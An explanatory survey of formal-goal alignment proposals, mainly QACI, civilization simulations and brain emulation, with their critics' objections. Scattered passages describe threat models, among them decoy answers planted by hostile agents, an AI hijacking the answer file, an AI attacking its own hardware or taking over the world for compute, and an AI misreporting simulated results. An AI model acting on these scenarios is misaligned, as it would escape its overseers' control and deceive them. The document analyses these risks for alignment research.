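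Her reason is that under a more modest plan, a careful group might build a safe AI with limited powers, only for a less careful company to destroy the world with a dangerous one six months later. An AI that immediately takes over all available matter leaves no room for a second one. Leake also hoped to get more computation out of that matter by writing the program for quantum computers, especially if they can efficiently solve problems that ordinary computers cannot, as most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The extra computing power might even make it possible to simulate Earth again.

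For nearly everyone now alive, a new simulation of Earth could be the only way to live again. Leake's list of components includes using such a simulation to recover the planet's whole population and admit them to a utopia once a satisfactory one exists. Philosophers have long disputed whether a re-created person is the same person as the one who died. Anyone who thinks they are different people will see the plan as killing all of humanity and leaving the future to copies.

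One reader had always assumed that people would end up living as uploads in a universe converted into computers, and so had never thought of separating the virtual world from the machine that runs it. The reader had also never considered that people might have values about the physical world as well as their own experiences. Leake has since drawn a similar distinction, between values about what the whole cosmos should be like and values about the places one wants to live in. A good virtual world could satisfy someone who wants to walk in a forest, but not someone who wants the actual Amazon to go on existing whether or not anyone visits it.

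On this point the original plan has an advantage over its generalization. If the AI's goal is whatever the researchers decide, it can guess early on that they wouldn't want it to dismantle Earth, which gives it a reason to hold back while it works out the rest. With an insulated goal-program, the same guess makes no difference, because the AI's goal is to run the program regardless of what the inhabitants think of how it obtained the computers.

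### A better use for a human imitation

The most detailed criticism came from a commenter who had once preferred this version of indirect normativity, and had studied decision theory for several years largely because of it, but had concluded that the approach doesn't work. The most straightforward goal-program contains an uploaded person, and the commenter argued that uploads will probably arrive later than the AI they are supposed to make safe. The commenter added that anyone who had a sensible imitation of a human could put it to better use.

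The suggested use is HCH, an arrangement in which a person, or a model of one, answers questions with the help of copies, who can consult further copies in turn. Together they could judge plans too complicated for any one of them. The commenter thought this would widen what he or she called the Goodhart boundary, the range of situations in which a goal still tracks what people care about. An AI guided by such judgements could act usefully in the world right away, without anyone having to turn the world into computronium.

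The AI would also have to be a mild optimizer, one that pursues its goal without pushing to extremes. The only method the commenter knew of was quantilization. A quantilizer starts from a range of ordinary plans, such as those a person might propose, and picks at random from the highest-scoring few per cent. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million is a disaster that scores very highly. An AI that always takes the top plan will choose such a disaster whenever one is available. An AI that picks at random from the best 1% will choose one at most once in 10,000 times, because narrowing the range to a hundredth can raise the share of bad plans at most a hundredfold. The commenter thought a more principled theory of mild optimization was the most valuable thing for decision theorists to work on.

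When someone later made a similar suggestion, asking why she didn't build a scheme such as HCH into QACI, Leake replied that it was unclear to her how to design one. She preferred to start without any AI and let the person inside take as long as necessary to invent a better scheme. Work in the real world has to finish before some company builds an AI that kills everyone, whereas the people inside the computation are the only ones there who can make progress. The disagreement is therefore partly about which is closer to being invented, a theory of caution or an AI that will reliably pursue the researchers' answer. A cautious AI guided by human imitations needs the theory soon, while Leake's approach can leave the theory to the researchers inside but needs an AI that will reliably pursue what they conclude.

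The commenter also doubted that there is an answer to wait for. Human values may not contain a final goal that a powerful optimizer could safely maximize, and reflection can go on indefinitely without reaching one. More likely, people will find a series of approximations, each reliable over a wider range of situations than the last. The AI would have to stay within the range of its current approximation and wait for the next.

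A formal goal can accommodate this to some extent. Leake has argued that the people inside can ask for an assistant that accepts correction and helps people improve the plan, even if they never settle on a final goal. But the AI must learn of this request before it does anything drastic, such as turning the planet into computers, or it will be too late to follow it. The commenter objected that the AI would have to be a mild optimizer from the start.

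## QACI: a goal defined by repeated counterfactual questions to one person

Later in 2022 Leake proposed the *question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI, which needs neither a brain scan nor a virtual environment. One person spends a day at an ordinary computer that contains a file. A *counterfactual* is what would have happened if one fact had been different, and here that fact is the file's content. The AI's goal refers to what the person would have written in reply to a different file. Each reply can become the next file, so the definition can cover decades of work even though the person actually works for only one day.

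Leake took the idea from PreDCA, a proposal by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy in which an AI looks for its user in a mathematical description of the universe and infers what that user wants. Leake found it hard to predict whether the inference would capture the right part of the user's mind, so in QACI the user writes the answer down instead.

### Twenty-seven years from one day

A small program first fills a file, called the question, with perhaps a gigabyte of random data and puts it on the user's computer. The user opens it, thinks for a day and sends back another file, called the answer. The rest of the AI starts running only after that, with a goal that depends on what the answer would have been if the question had been different.

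The question the user receives on the real day is random data, so their response to it hardly matters. The two files identify the user at one moment before the AI existed, and they contain very little information about the user's values. An AI that questioned its user in the ordinary way could manipulate the user or tamper with the replies, but this AI cannot do either to a person in its own past. It also doesn't choose the wording of the questions, so it cannot search for wording that would confuse the user into giving a convenient answer.

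The definition replaces the noise with a fixed request, such as "what should the utility function be?", padded to the length of the original file. A user who finds a readable sentence there can tell at once that the situation is hypothetical, because the real file is random. The user, who already knows how the scheme works, is then supposed to start on the problem. A character in Leake's dialogue asks whether someone might go crazy on realizing that they are in a hypothetical situation. Leake thinks some people understand the idea well enough to act sensibly anyway, and claims she could do so herself.

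Nobody is likely to define a good future in a day, so the user writes down any progress and returns a formula that invokes the interval again, with these notes as the new question. The next user is the same person on the same morning, who knows about the previous attempt only from the notes. This repeats until a user returns an answer that begins with an agreed phrase, meaning that the work is finished, followed by a goal in formal mathematics. The AI doesn't have to interpret English, because the definition passes each file on unchanged and checks only for the phrase.

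A chain of 10,000 one-day intervals amounts to about 27 years of work. Leake later suggested intervals of about a week, which would extend the same chain to about 192 years. The user doesn't age, and no time passes in the outside world.

Only the file passes from one user to the next. A gigabyte of plain text holds roughly 170 million words, but a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours can read only 120,000, less than a thousandth of the file. Reading time is therefore the bottleneck. Each user has to trust the previous user's summary, and a mistake in it could persist for years. Software would help, since the file can itself be a program that organizes the notes. It is still uncertain how much research can be done in one-day pieces, a question that experimenters have approached by having people work in short shifts and hand their work to the next person.

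One commenter worried that the user might be hit by a truck while out walking, or drop a cup on the keyboard and send gibberish that happens to parse as mathematics. If such an accident happens on one day in 10,000, and a single failure breaks the chain, a chain of 10,000 days has only a 37% chance of reaching the end. Leake proposed asking many copies at each step, perhaps a thousand with slightly different questions, and discarding garbled or missing replies. Even two copies would reduce the risk of losing a given day to one in 100 million, and the risk of losing at least one day in the chain to about one in 10,000.

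That calculation assumes that the failures are independent. But the copies are all the same person, so if one falls for a bad idea, the rest may too. Leake had no answer to this, but she thought it unlikely enough that the plan was still promising.

The commenter also asked what would happen to all these people when their day ended. If the AI simulates them in enough detail, they may be conscious. The AI could save them on disk or, since the process is deterministic, compute them again later and give them a place in whatever world results. Leake said she would probably be fine with these local deaths if she were the user, given the stakes.

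The user can also request the result of any calculation, however long it would take. Christiano gave his hypothetical person much the same power. A search through programs on that scale could turn up hostile agents.

### The definition in mathematical form

Leake and Persson's 2023 *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* sets out the whole definition mathematically. Leake had no mathematical training and said she was doing the work because barely anyone else would. A simplified version follows.

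Let α be the starting state of a possible universe together with the rules by which it develops. Its weight P(α) is greater for universes with shorter descriptions. A world-state ω is a complete description of a universe at one moment, and F(ω) is the weight of that moment. In the version that Leake and Persson sketch, a quantum computer runs each universe step by step, and the weight of the state after n steps is roughly proportional to

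1 / (n + 1)².

A simpler rule would halve the weight at every step, but then step 1,000 would have about 10²⁹⁸ times less weight than step 10, and a universe as old as ours would have almost no weight. With the squared rule, step 1,000 has 8,281 times less weight than step 10. A reader thought the squared rule was arbitrary. In the dialogue, Leake defends it by saying that one has to pick something, and that this is a simple rule that works.

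The definition next has to find the question file, q, inside a world-state. It considers pairs of programs, f and g. The program f splits a world-state into the file and everything else, written τ (tau), while g reassembles a world-state with a different file, q′, in place of the original:

f(ω) = (q, τ) and g(q′, τ) = ω′.

The function f must return q′ and the same τ when applied to the altered world-state ω′. Suppose a toy world consists of the six digits 101100 and the file is the first two. Then q is 10 and τ is 1100. Replacing the file with q′ = 01 gives ω′ = 011100, from which f recovers 01 and 1100.

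This requirement alone is too loose, because a pair of programs could satisfy it while rearranging half of history every time the file changed. Each pair therefore receives a weight:

w(f, g) = K(f, g) × F(ω) × the average of S(b) / T(b) over all possible files b.

Here K(f, g) measures how simple the two programs are. When file b replaces q, S(b) measures how much of their past the original and altered world-states share, and T(b) is the number of steps f and g take. The formula favours short, fast programs that change the file without changing the past.

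The file is large and random because f could otherwise contain a copy of it instead of reading it from the world. If the file is a gigabyte of random data, the copy alone would take about eight billion bits. A program that reads the memory of a certain computer at a certain time would be far shorter, so it would have almost all the weight.

Two more blocks of data, called observations, help identify our world. One dates from before the question, and the other from between the question and the AI's launch. They might contain Wikipedia, a language model, the AI's own code and a full explanation of QACI.

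The answer, r, is harder to find because nobody knows its contents in advance, and an unrestricted search would return whatever string was easiest to locate. Leake and Persson therefore attach a signature to each answer, a long code calculated from the answer and the question. The signature has to be feasible for people to calculate but infeasible for the AI or for f and g. One way might be to use a signature that requires a quantum computer and restrict the AI to ordinary computers. The proposed signature is 2³¹ bits long, about 270 megabytes.

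The definition then searches the futures of ω′ for signed answers. For each way of finding one, it uses only the closest matches in time, so that the user's own reply should outweigh anything a later AI might plant. The weight of an answer is

A(r | q′) = the sum of w(f, g) over all pairs that find r, signed for q′, in a future of ω′.

A finished answer is a piece of mathematics that evaluates to a scoring function u, which gives every possible action a a number between 0 and 1. Answers that don't evaluate to such a function drop out. Let h be a complete hypothesis about which universe this is and where in it the question and the observations are, with weight W(h), and let P(u | h) be the share of the answers under h that yield u. The AI's goal is then

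Score(a) = Σ W(h) × P(u | h) × u(a), summed over all h and u.

For each h the shares add up to 1, so a hypothesis doesn't lose influence merely because its answers are hard to find.

The AI outputs the single action it expects to score highest, such as a computer command, and stops. Leake expects a powerful AI to use that action to build and launch a better AI. A reader objected that an AI would have to be strongly superintelligent before this scheme did anything useful, and wanted a system whose power people could increase gradually. Earlier versions of QACI scored whole worlds. A member of Orthogonal said that scoring actions instead should let a weaker AI return something modest, such as a textbook or advice.

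### Simulating the universe from its beginning

Taken literally, the definition requires computing the history of the universe from its first moment. *To MIRI-style folk, you can’t simulate the universe from the beginning*, addressed to researchers in the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that no intelligence could do this. Much of the world is chaotic, so tiny errors grow until a simulation no longer resembles what happened. A computer inside the universe is also too small to hold an exact copy of it.

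A defender of QACI replied that there might be enough room, because the region that can have affected us so far is smaller than the region we can still affect. A vast quantum computer might therefore eventually simulate our whole past, if it could find the right starting conditions. The defender also argued that the AI doesn't need to run this simulation, since it can act on a range of guesses about the answer and refine them as it goes.

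The objector accepted that the mathematics did not break in the way the post had assumed, but still rejected the first reply. The objector thought no computer would ever recover, to five decimal places, the air temperature at a given point above the ocean at the moment the apple hit Newton's head. QACI doesn't need that figure, but it does need a reasonable guess about what a person would conclude after 10,000 days of notes, and small differences can grow in a chain of reasoning too. The reply rebuts the charge of impossibility but doesn't establish how good the guesses would be.

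The objector advised rewriting the definition to start from a patch of space and time around the user and the AI, with assumptions about what happens at the edges. That would bring the mathematics closer to how an AI would have to reason in practice. The 2023 version nevertheless starts from α.

### Finding the wrong file or the wrong future

An exact definition can still refer to something unintended. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an earlier attempt at the mathematics, lists several ways this could happen. Programs that find the file in the real world might return garbage when the file is replaced, and the garbage could outweigh the real answers. Accidental details of how the definition encodes programs could also dominate the result. One possible remedy is to have the user compare pairs of actions in both orders and count only consistent preferences, so that more of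 the noise cancels out.

Leake worries more about decoys planted by another agent than about such accidental errors, and a small example shows why. Suppose correct locations have 60% of the weight, and the user's scoring function gives action A 0.9 and action B 0.5. If the other 40% is random and averages 0.5 for both actions, A wins by 0.74 to 0.50. If a hostile agent controls that 40% and scores A at 0 and B at 1, B wins by 0.70 to 0.54.

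Such an agent would most obviously come from the future, and the earlier sketch let the search find users at any point in time. The 2023 version is meant to exclude these decoys by placing the question between the two observations and preferring the earliest signed answers. It may also replace the simple average with a bargaining rule called Rose, which aims to reduce the gains from threats between scoring functions.

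These measures may not be enough if quantum physics produces many branching histories, as the many-worlds interpretation holds, because an alien superintelligence might use the branches to produce every possible file, including copies of ours. Leake asked for someone with a much better grasp of physics to work out whether this was a real danger. A commenter had already raised a similar scenario, in which aliens fake the whole setting for every possible stream of personal data. Leake wasn't confident that her defences would stop them, and suggested that cryptography might help.

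The intervals are also vulnerable. During one of the hypothetical days, somebody might launch an AI that discovers its situation, takes over the answer file and asks for as many paperclips as possible. Leake could only hope that this would never happen, and doubted that having a thousand copies check one another would help, since the AI could hack them all. A longer chain doesn't increase the risk from other laboratories, because the world outside the room is the same on all 10,000 days. But it probably does increase the danger inside the room, because the notes will contain more and more knowledge about how to build powerful AI.

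Another critic questioned the counterfactuals themselves, because replacing a random file with 27 years of notes describes a very strange history. If the mathematical rule for constructing that history is slightly wrong, each further step may be stranger than the last. The critic wanted the AI to remain uncertain about the rule and to consider how people would want it to reason. Leake thought a correct rule would be enough, and that building human intentions into this part of the reasoning would be difficult and probably unnecessary.

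Even if the search finds the intended person, that person may be a poor choice. One critic gave the examples of Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Either they lacked good values, or they had them and made terrible mistakes, and QACI would have to rule out both possibilities. A defender was 60% confident that nearly everyone would converge on the same values if they were rational enough, and suggested that the users would in any case be alignment researchers, who tend to be altruistic. The critic answered that people could have said the same of Bankman-Fried before his fraud came to light.

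The critic would not trust even their own reflection with so much power, and preferred a social process that most people could justifiably trust. QACI allows for this in principle, since the user can design such a process and return it as the answer. But one person would still design it alone, with enormous power at stake.

### Whether anyone can build an AI that pursues a formula

Leake illustrated QACI with two imaginary programs. The first, "aligned-AI-part-1.exe", produces the random file and collects the answer. The second, "aligned-AI-part-2.exe", launches an AI that improves itself until it is superintelligent, while always trying to maximize whatever the formula defines. A programmer could write most of the first program in an afternoon. A commenter objected that no one knew how to create the second, and that deciding what to do with such a program was not the difficult part.

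Another participant replied that finding a goal that would lead to a good future would be real progress, even though nobody can yet train an AI to have an arbitrary goal. The participant compared it to quantilizers, which advanced the theory of mild optimization without solving it. Leake asked the critic what they would do with the second program if they had it, because choosing the goal seemed to her to be a hard part. The critic was not sure, but would probably try to work out a good goal outside any simulation, and might resort to simulating people if time were running out. The critic expected that the world would probably have ended before anyone could write such a program. If it hadn't, the critic thought research on AIs that accept correction would probably have produced better options.

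The two sides disagree about whether people will learn to install a chosen goal in an AI before they know what goal to choose. QACI would be ready to use if they do, but it would have little use if they learn both at the same time or never learn to install a goal. The critic's prediction is hard to test, but current training methods give it some support, because they provide no place to insert a formula that the finished system must then maximize.

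Leake's method was to solve each problem assuming the other had a solution, then combine the results. This is a reasonable way to divide the work if the two solutions fit together. Her plan depends heavily on that fit, because the AI must pursue only its score and run in a box so secure that its chosen action is its only influence on the world. Leake admits that without such a box, the AI might attack its own hardware or take over the world for more computing power. This risk arises because she has a narrower requirement, which is only that the AI do its best to answer a mathematical problem.

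Another commenter asked why the AI would be careful while it gathered the resources to make better guesses. The commenter argued that any technique that could guarantee this would already have solved most of the alignment problem. Leake replied that the AI would restrain itself because it could guess that the user disliked damage. Long discussions with Leake had mostly persuaded one participant that the plan could work, but that participant worried about the opposite failure, in which the AI is so unsure of its goal that it does nothing forever.

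There are at least partial theories of the reasoning such an AI would need. The earlier mathematical sketch proposed something like logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Leake at first also suggested *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which a commenter on the insulated goal-program had offered as a rough solution to part of the problem. In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, an agent plans for the worst case over a set of probability distributions, because the real world may be too complicated for any single distribution the agent can handle. In the physicalist version, the agent describes the universe without putting itself at the centre, and tries to determine which computations, including its own, the universe is running.

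This can fairly be called a first approximation to a language for stating such a goal, but it falls far short of the second program because it doesn't give engineers a way to make a working system pursue what the language expresses. By 2023 Leake herself had doubts about the theory. She found some of its philosophical consequences concerning, though possibly temporary, and didn't expect Kosoy's research to be finished in time. She wanted to build the simplest machine worth the risk of launching. The theoretical work continues and has funding until about the end of 2027, according to ALTER (2026), the Israeli organization through which Kosoy receives her salary.

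Leake also argued that the lack of a published method for building a powerful AI that coherently pursues a goal is weak evidence of how hard it is to find one. She thought that publishing such a method would soon bring about the end of the world, so anyone still alive would never have seen one published. One reader replied that this amounts to refusing to learn from evidence where the stakes are highest. Another pointed out that a goal-seeking AI is deadly only if it is also capable, and cited ChaosGPT, a language-model agent that achieved nothing after its builder told it to destroy humanity. Even if Leake's argument is right, it removes one reason to think the problem is hard but gives no reason to think it is easy.

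### What Orthogonal set out to do

Leake founded Orthogonal in 2023, when she had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Other organizations hoped to buy time by restraining AI, and Orthogonal said in its founding announcement it intended to be "the research that this time is being bought for".

Orthogonal's strategy was to start with a story of how the world survives, however unlikely, and work backwards to the research it required. The story kept Leake's earlier division of the work into designing a goal and building an AI to pursue it, with QACI as the leading candidate for the goal. Leake thought it was a mistake to build a system without clear goals and then try to align it. She hoped to use existing AI as a tool for designing the AI that would pursue the goal, and imagined that Orthogonal might eventually ask the large AI companies to merge and help.

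The argument for using a formula was that an AI that improves itself may come to describe the world in terms so different that "diamond" or "happiness" no longer refers to anything definite. A member of Orthogonal argued that telling an AI to maximize diamonds is therefore harder than alignment, because one would have to define diamonds in terms of physics. A piece of data is easier to specify, and it can be used to locate a person who can work out the rest of the goal.

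One reader replied that morality depends on recognizing countless fuzzy features, which no simple formula could capture. This objection is weaker against QACI than against most formal goals, because QACI's formula contains almost no morality and relies on the user to supply it. Another reader thought that no fixed goal, formal or not, could keep people and AIs in agreement as both changed, and that alignment would have to be a continuous process.

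Leake doubted that the plan would save more than half of possible futures, or perhaps even a tenth, but she believed it would account for most of those that anyone did save. She expected governance efforts to gain a few years at most.

Work on the formal goal was public, but Leake considered work on building an AI to pursue that goal too hazardous to publish. She asked people with ideas about this to contact her privately. Outsiders therefore have little evidence of progress on the part of the plan that critics doubt most. Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan* indexes the public posts, and Leake promised to keep the index up to date. It is unclear whether anyone at Orthogonal was still working on QACI in 2026.

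## Simulating a whole civilization

QACI has one person do decades of work in one-day pieces, and each of those days takes place in a world where other people are building AI. *Counterfactual Civilization Simulation* would remove both limits by giving the researchers a planet to themselves, long before anyone else lived on it. A student wrote the plan in 2024 as an application to join a project led by the alignment researcher Johannes Mayer.

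Mayer asked applicants for a plan to save the world under generous assumptions. They were to suppose that a discrete model, in which even time advances in steps, describes reality perfectly, that they know the laws of physics and the present state of the world exactly, and that they can instantly complete any computation that needs only finite memory. The student added a rule against telling anyone about these powers, because otherwise the best plan would be to ask experienced alignment researchers how to use them. The student proposed simulating such researchers instead.

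People like Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would enter a container called the vessel. The vessel would also hold enough other people to sustain a population, along with the offices, laboratories and farms they need. The computer copies everything in the vessel, runs its model of Earth back about two billion years and puts the copy on the surface. The settlers know that they are in a simulation. They build a society that takes the dangers of AI seriously, and they work on alignment for as long as they need. When they have an answer, they put it in a second vessel, marked so that the program will recognize it. The program outputs the contents and stops.

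The student hoped to receive instructions for a "pivotal act", a decisive action that would end the danger. The instructions might be code for a safe AI that would carry out the act. If safe AI turned out to be impossible, the settlers might explain how to build a society like theirs.

### Finding the vessel among the atoms

The computer has a complete list of particles, but nothing in the list is labelled as a person, a farm or even a planet. So the student would mount a flag on the vessel. The flag would be a square grid of chromium and zirconium tiles whose pattern encodes data about Earth. It could encode all of Wikipedia, though the student thought a few bytes would be enough. Both metals are rare enough that such a grid is unlikely to form naturally, but cheap enough to buy. The program would find the flag and copy a fixed volume below it.

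The student worked out part of the search mathematically, starting from quarks. A neutron, for example, is a point with exactly two down quarks, one up quark and no others within a neutron's radius. Protons and neutrons identify atoms, and counting atoms gives the density of each of the 118 elements in any region. For a region where a tile should be, the mismatch is

M = the sum of |dₖ − μₖ| / σₖ over all 118 elements k.

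Here dₖ is the density of element k in the region, μₖ is its average density in real tiles of the right metal, and σₖ is how much that density normally varies between tiles. The program adds up M for every tile in the grid, and the flag is where the total is lowest.

In the formula as first posted, positive and negative differences could cancel out. If a region had too much chromium by three times the normal variation and too little iron by the same margin, its mismatch would be 3 − 3 = 0, a perfect score, instead of 6. The student noticed the error seven hours later. The corrected formula divides by zero for most of the 118 elements, because they will be absent from every sample tile and their σₖ will be zero. Setting a minimum for σₖ would solve this, but somebody would have to notice the problem before launching an AI whose goal contained the formula.

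Deliberate imitation is harder to prevent, because the search accepts the best match anywhere, so it is vulnerable to the same kind of decoys as QACI. The student left this problem open but suggested that the formula might also use the distances to nearby galaxies. That could exclude remote imitators but would hardly help against one on Earth.

### What a society adds to a team

A society can keep training new researchers, including people who think the founders were wrong, while a team of researchers grows old and copies of one person share that person's blind spots. If 500 settlers increased by 1% a year, they would number ten million after about 1,000 years, enough to support universities, courts and rival schools of thought that look for errors in each other's work. Teachers and working institutions would also preserve knowledge, whereas in QACI it all has to pass through a file that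 one person reads in a day.

Growth also changes who does the research. A few hundred people can't run a modern economy, so the first generations would spend most of their time growing food and repairing equipment. The founders would probably die long before their society could spare many people for alignment research. Descendants whom nobody had selected would do most of that research, and the founders would influence them mainly through the schools and laws they left behind. The student expected a saner and better coordinated society than ours, but had not yet decided who or what should go in the vessel to make that likely.

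The settlers would probably not survive at the chosen date, two billion years ago. The student picked it as about the earliest time with enough oxygen, but most geological estimates put oxygen then below a tenth of today's level. By comparison, the air at the summit of Everest has about a third of the oxygen at sea level. There were also no land plants, so there was no wood or coal. A date around 400 million years ago would solve the breathing problem and still leave the settlers more time than they could plausibly use.

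### Who sends the answer

If the settlers died out, another intelligent species might eventually evolve and send its own answer, or an AI that had outlived its makers might send one. The student therefore wanted a regular sign that the settlers were alive. If a century passes without a minimum amount of radio-frequency radiation leaving the atmosphere, the program stops and returns an error message with a few snapshots of the settlement. With the exercise's instant computer, the student could study the snapshots and try again with different settlers, but an AI whose goal refers to one particular run would have no second attempt.

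The risk of an irreversible disaster limits how much time the settlers have. If that risk were only 0.1% per century, they would have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 37% chance of lasting 100,000, but only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a million. Even a careful society should therefore plan to answer within thousands of years.

The radio test shows only that something is transmitting. An automatic beacon could keep transmitting after everyone had died, and a dictatorship or a hostile AI that knew the rule would have good reason to maintain the signal. The student accepted that the plan needed more and better checks.

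Whoever is first to complete the second vessel determines the answer. Many people would need to know the pattern for the second flag, since it might be lost if only a few did. But any government or faction that learned it could send its own answer without waiting for the others to agree. The settlers could divide the pattern among several institutions, provided those institutions stayed independent for thousands of years.

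Sending the answer also ends the settlers' world, because the program stops when it receives one. The student guessed that the settlers might include scans of their own brains in the answer so that they could join the people outside. Anyone they didn't scan would have no future, so a society that cared about its members might never reply. The rule therefore favours senders who care little about their neighbours. The program could instead record the answer and continue, which would remove this reason not to reply.

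The student thinks the most likely sender is a friendly AI built by the settlers, since it could reason better than they could about what our world needs. In that case, the settlers must solve alignment for themselves before they can help anyone else, and if they fail, a hostile AI could write the message. carado suggested that the researchers in QACI avoid running computations that need a lot of computing power until they had either proved them safe or slowly and carefully built an aligned AI that accepts correction. This advice would be easier to follow on a planet with no competing companies. But every group in every generation would have to follow it, even though the founders would probably have brought much of the knowledge needed to build an AI.

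The program simulates only a sphere around the Sun, to keep out aliens and distant AIs. The student wasn't sure the solar system would behave normally without the rest of the galaxy.

### One world, at the price of exact physics

While working on the plan, the student realized that it could also serve as a formal goal. An outer AI would pursue whatever the settlers' answer specified. As with Christiano's definition, the AI would reason about the simulation without running it. The second vessel could contain more metal tiles, with a pattern that encoded a mathematical expression.

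The student thought this would be safer than QACI but harder to achieve. An error or a harmful idea can enter at any step of QACI's long chain, whereas simulating a civilization takes only one call. The settlers can also delay AI for as long as they like. But whoever writes the goal must specify physics accurately enough to simulate people on Earth, possibly for billions of years. QACI leaves the AI to infer the physics, needs only an exact definition of a counterfactual, and reads its answer from an ordinary computer file.

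The student also claimed that the plan has the advantage of avoiding the universal prior, and any hostile agents that prior might favour, because it selects a single world directly. This is true in the exercise, where the present state of the world is known. But a real AI would not know the position of every atom in the vessel, so it would have to weigh the many possible worlds that fit its evidence. The definition would therefore need a prior unless the author could supply the complete state as data.

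People could build the vessel and its flag, but no real computer could do the rest. Quantum mechanics rules out measuring the exact state of every particle, and the student's formulas ignore quantum physics. A machine that tracked each atom in the solar system would probably need more atoms than the solar system contains. Running Earth backwards is harder still, because part of the information about Earth two billion years ago is in light that left it then and is now billions of light years away. Some discrete models can't be run backwards, since two different pasts may lead to the same present.

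The exercise is still useful because it sets aside limits on computing power and shows which problems remain. The student's unfinished tasks include recognizing the right people, protecting the answer from impostors, building an AI that will maximize a given mathematical function, and making sure nobody builds a dangerous AI in the meantime. The settlers have two billion simulated years, but the people outside still have to finish designing the goal and the AI before someone else builds a dangerous one. The student thought it quite unlikely that they would pursue the plan full-time, and found it suspicious that the plan had grown out of the first idea that came to mind.

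### Evolving the researchers

A different plan, published on an effective altruism forum, starts the simulation without any people. With unlimited computing power and a perfect record of human evolution, one could simulate that evolution. The resulting humans could make themselves superintelligent or spend thousands of subjective years on alignment. Without the record, one could evolve intelligent aliens and rely on what they would want after careful reflection, an idea the writer credited to Christiano. In either case, the simulated beings would have no founders to tell them about an output channel and no obvious reason to help the outside world.

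Since nobody has unlimited computing power, the writer proposed imitating only the features of evolution that matter most for values, perhaps including pair-bonding and the ability to work out what others are thinking. The result would be a *successor AI* that would inherit the future with values roughly like ours. The last few generations could be bred for caution and cooperation, much as people bred dogs from wolves.

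The argument depends on a distinction between a list of values and the process that produced them. Deleting novelty from the list could lead to a future in which everyone repeats one ideal experience forever, but a small change to human evolution might do much less damage. The writer thought it quite possible that fewer than 100 features would preserve half of what people would value on reflection. There is little evidence either way, because we can study only one species with human-level intelligence. If human values depend on thousands of accidents, the successor's values could be very different from ours.

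The writer put the chance that simulating a civilization was a good idea at under 20%. A simulation could avoid many of evolution's inefficiencies, but it would probably need too much computing power to compete with ordinary AI development. Developers might use a method that needed three times as much computing power, but perhaps not one that needed a thousand times as much.

### Comparing many civilizations

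Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on decision theory, later suggested simulating many civilizations and comparing their conclusions. He imagined someone whose obedient AI has obtained enormous computing power but is no better at philosophy than its owner. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave an example in which the AI announces that only reducing suffering matters, but its "suffering" turns out to basically mean training loss, the error score that training tries to lower. The owner is afraid to ask further questions, because the AI might be able to argue persuasively for almost any answer while saying only what it believes.

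Kokotajlo asked why the owner couldn't tell the AI to do 10,000 years of philosophy, using only styles of reasoning that the owner would accept. Dai thought the owner, or even a whole society, might be too biased or corrupted to be a good starting point, so he wanted a diverse range of societies. Some of their arguments might be dangerous to read, so he would first store all the results securely and use simple programs to gather statistics. These could include how many civilizations believed they had solved ethics or decision theory, how many distinct solutions they had found, and which kinds of society tended to favour each one. The owner could then decide which ideas were worth the risk of a closer look.

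Another participant doubted that a civilization would be bad at philosophy yet wise enough to see this weakness and able to acquire so much computing power. Dai replied that even a very competent civilization should want the check, because thousands or millions of simulations would take few resources compared with a universe's worth wasted on a philosophical mistake. This argument is persuasive if the simulations do take few resources and the AI runs them honestly. The owner no longer has to trust the AI's philosophy, but still has to trust it to produce civilizations that are really different and to report their conclusions accurately.

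Cruder models might help with some of the same questions. According to the Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, simulations are promising tools for studying how values change and how to reduce catastrophic risks, but people could misuse such research.

A large number of civilizations doesn't guarantee many independent opinions. They may all make the same mistake because they evolved under similar pressures, or because the same AI designed them. For numerical estimates, if the errors of any two civilizations have a correlation of 0.1, averaging 1,000 of them is only about as informative as averaging 10 independent ones:

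1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) ≈ 10.

The percentages also depend on which civilizations the owner simulates. If half of them descend from cooperative species and half from solitary ones, a view common among the cooperative species may have 50% support. If nine in ten descend from cooperative species, the same view would have 90% support, even though nobody had found a new argument for it.

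## Emulated researchers on real computers

Simulating whole civilizations takes more computing power than anyone has. A more modest plan is to emulate the brains of a few dozen alignment researchers, run them on real machines faster than real time, and have people outside apply the emulations' discoveries. At 1,000 times normal speed, each researcher would experience about 83 years in one calendar month, and a team of 50 would do more than 4,000 person-years of work.

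The plan needs faithful copies of particular people. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) drew the distinction the field still uses between a simulation, which reproduces a brain's outward behaviour, and an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would remember the event or report that it had no such memory.

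### From a brain to a running person

Emulating a researcher begins with a scan that destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with electron microscopes. A newer method swells the tissue with a gel so cheaper light microscopes can resolve the connections between neurons. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning a human brain this way would occupy 16,000 microscopes for a year and cost roughly $4 billion. Its author worked out many of the figures with a language model and presents them as rough.

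Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the worm *C. elegans* to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. But the newest software makes far fewer errors, so the remaining obstacles to this step seem to be money and engineering.

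Nobody yet knows how to infer each cell's behaviour from its structure. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect and how many synapses, or contact points, they share, but not how strong each synapse is or how readily each cell fires. Recordings from a living brain could fill some of these gaps, but no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect coverage of large brains to remain limited for the foreseeable future.

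The rules for how synapses change over hours and days are even harder to find, and most models leave them out. According to the memo, an emulation with frozen synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories. It could not follow a long proof or work on alignment for 83 years. Slightly wrong rules might be more dangerous than missing ones because they would be harder to notice. The memo compares their effect to that of long-term drug use, which can leave a person recognizable but change how they learn and feel.

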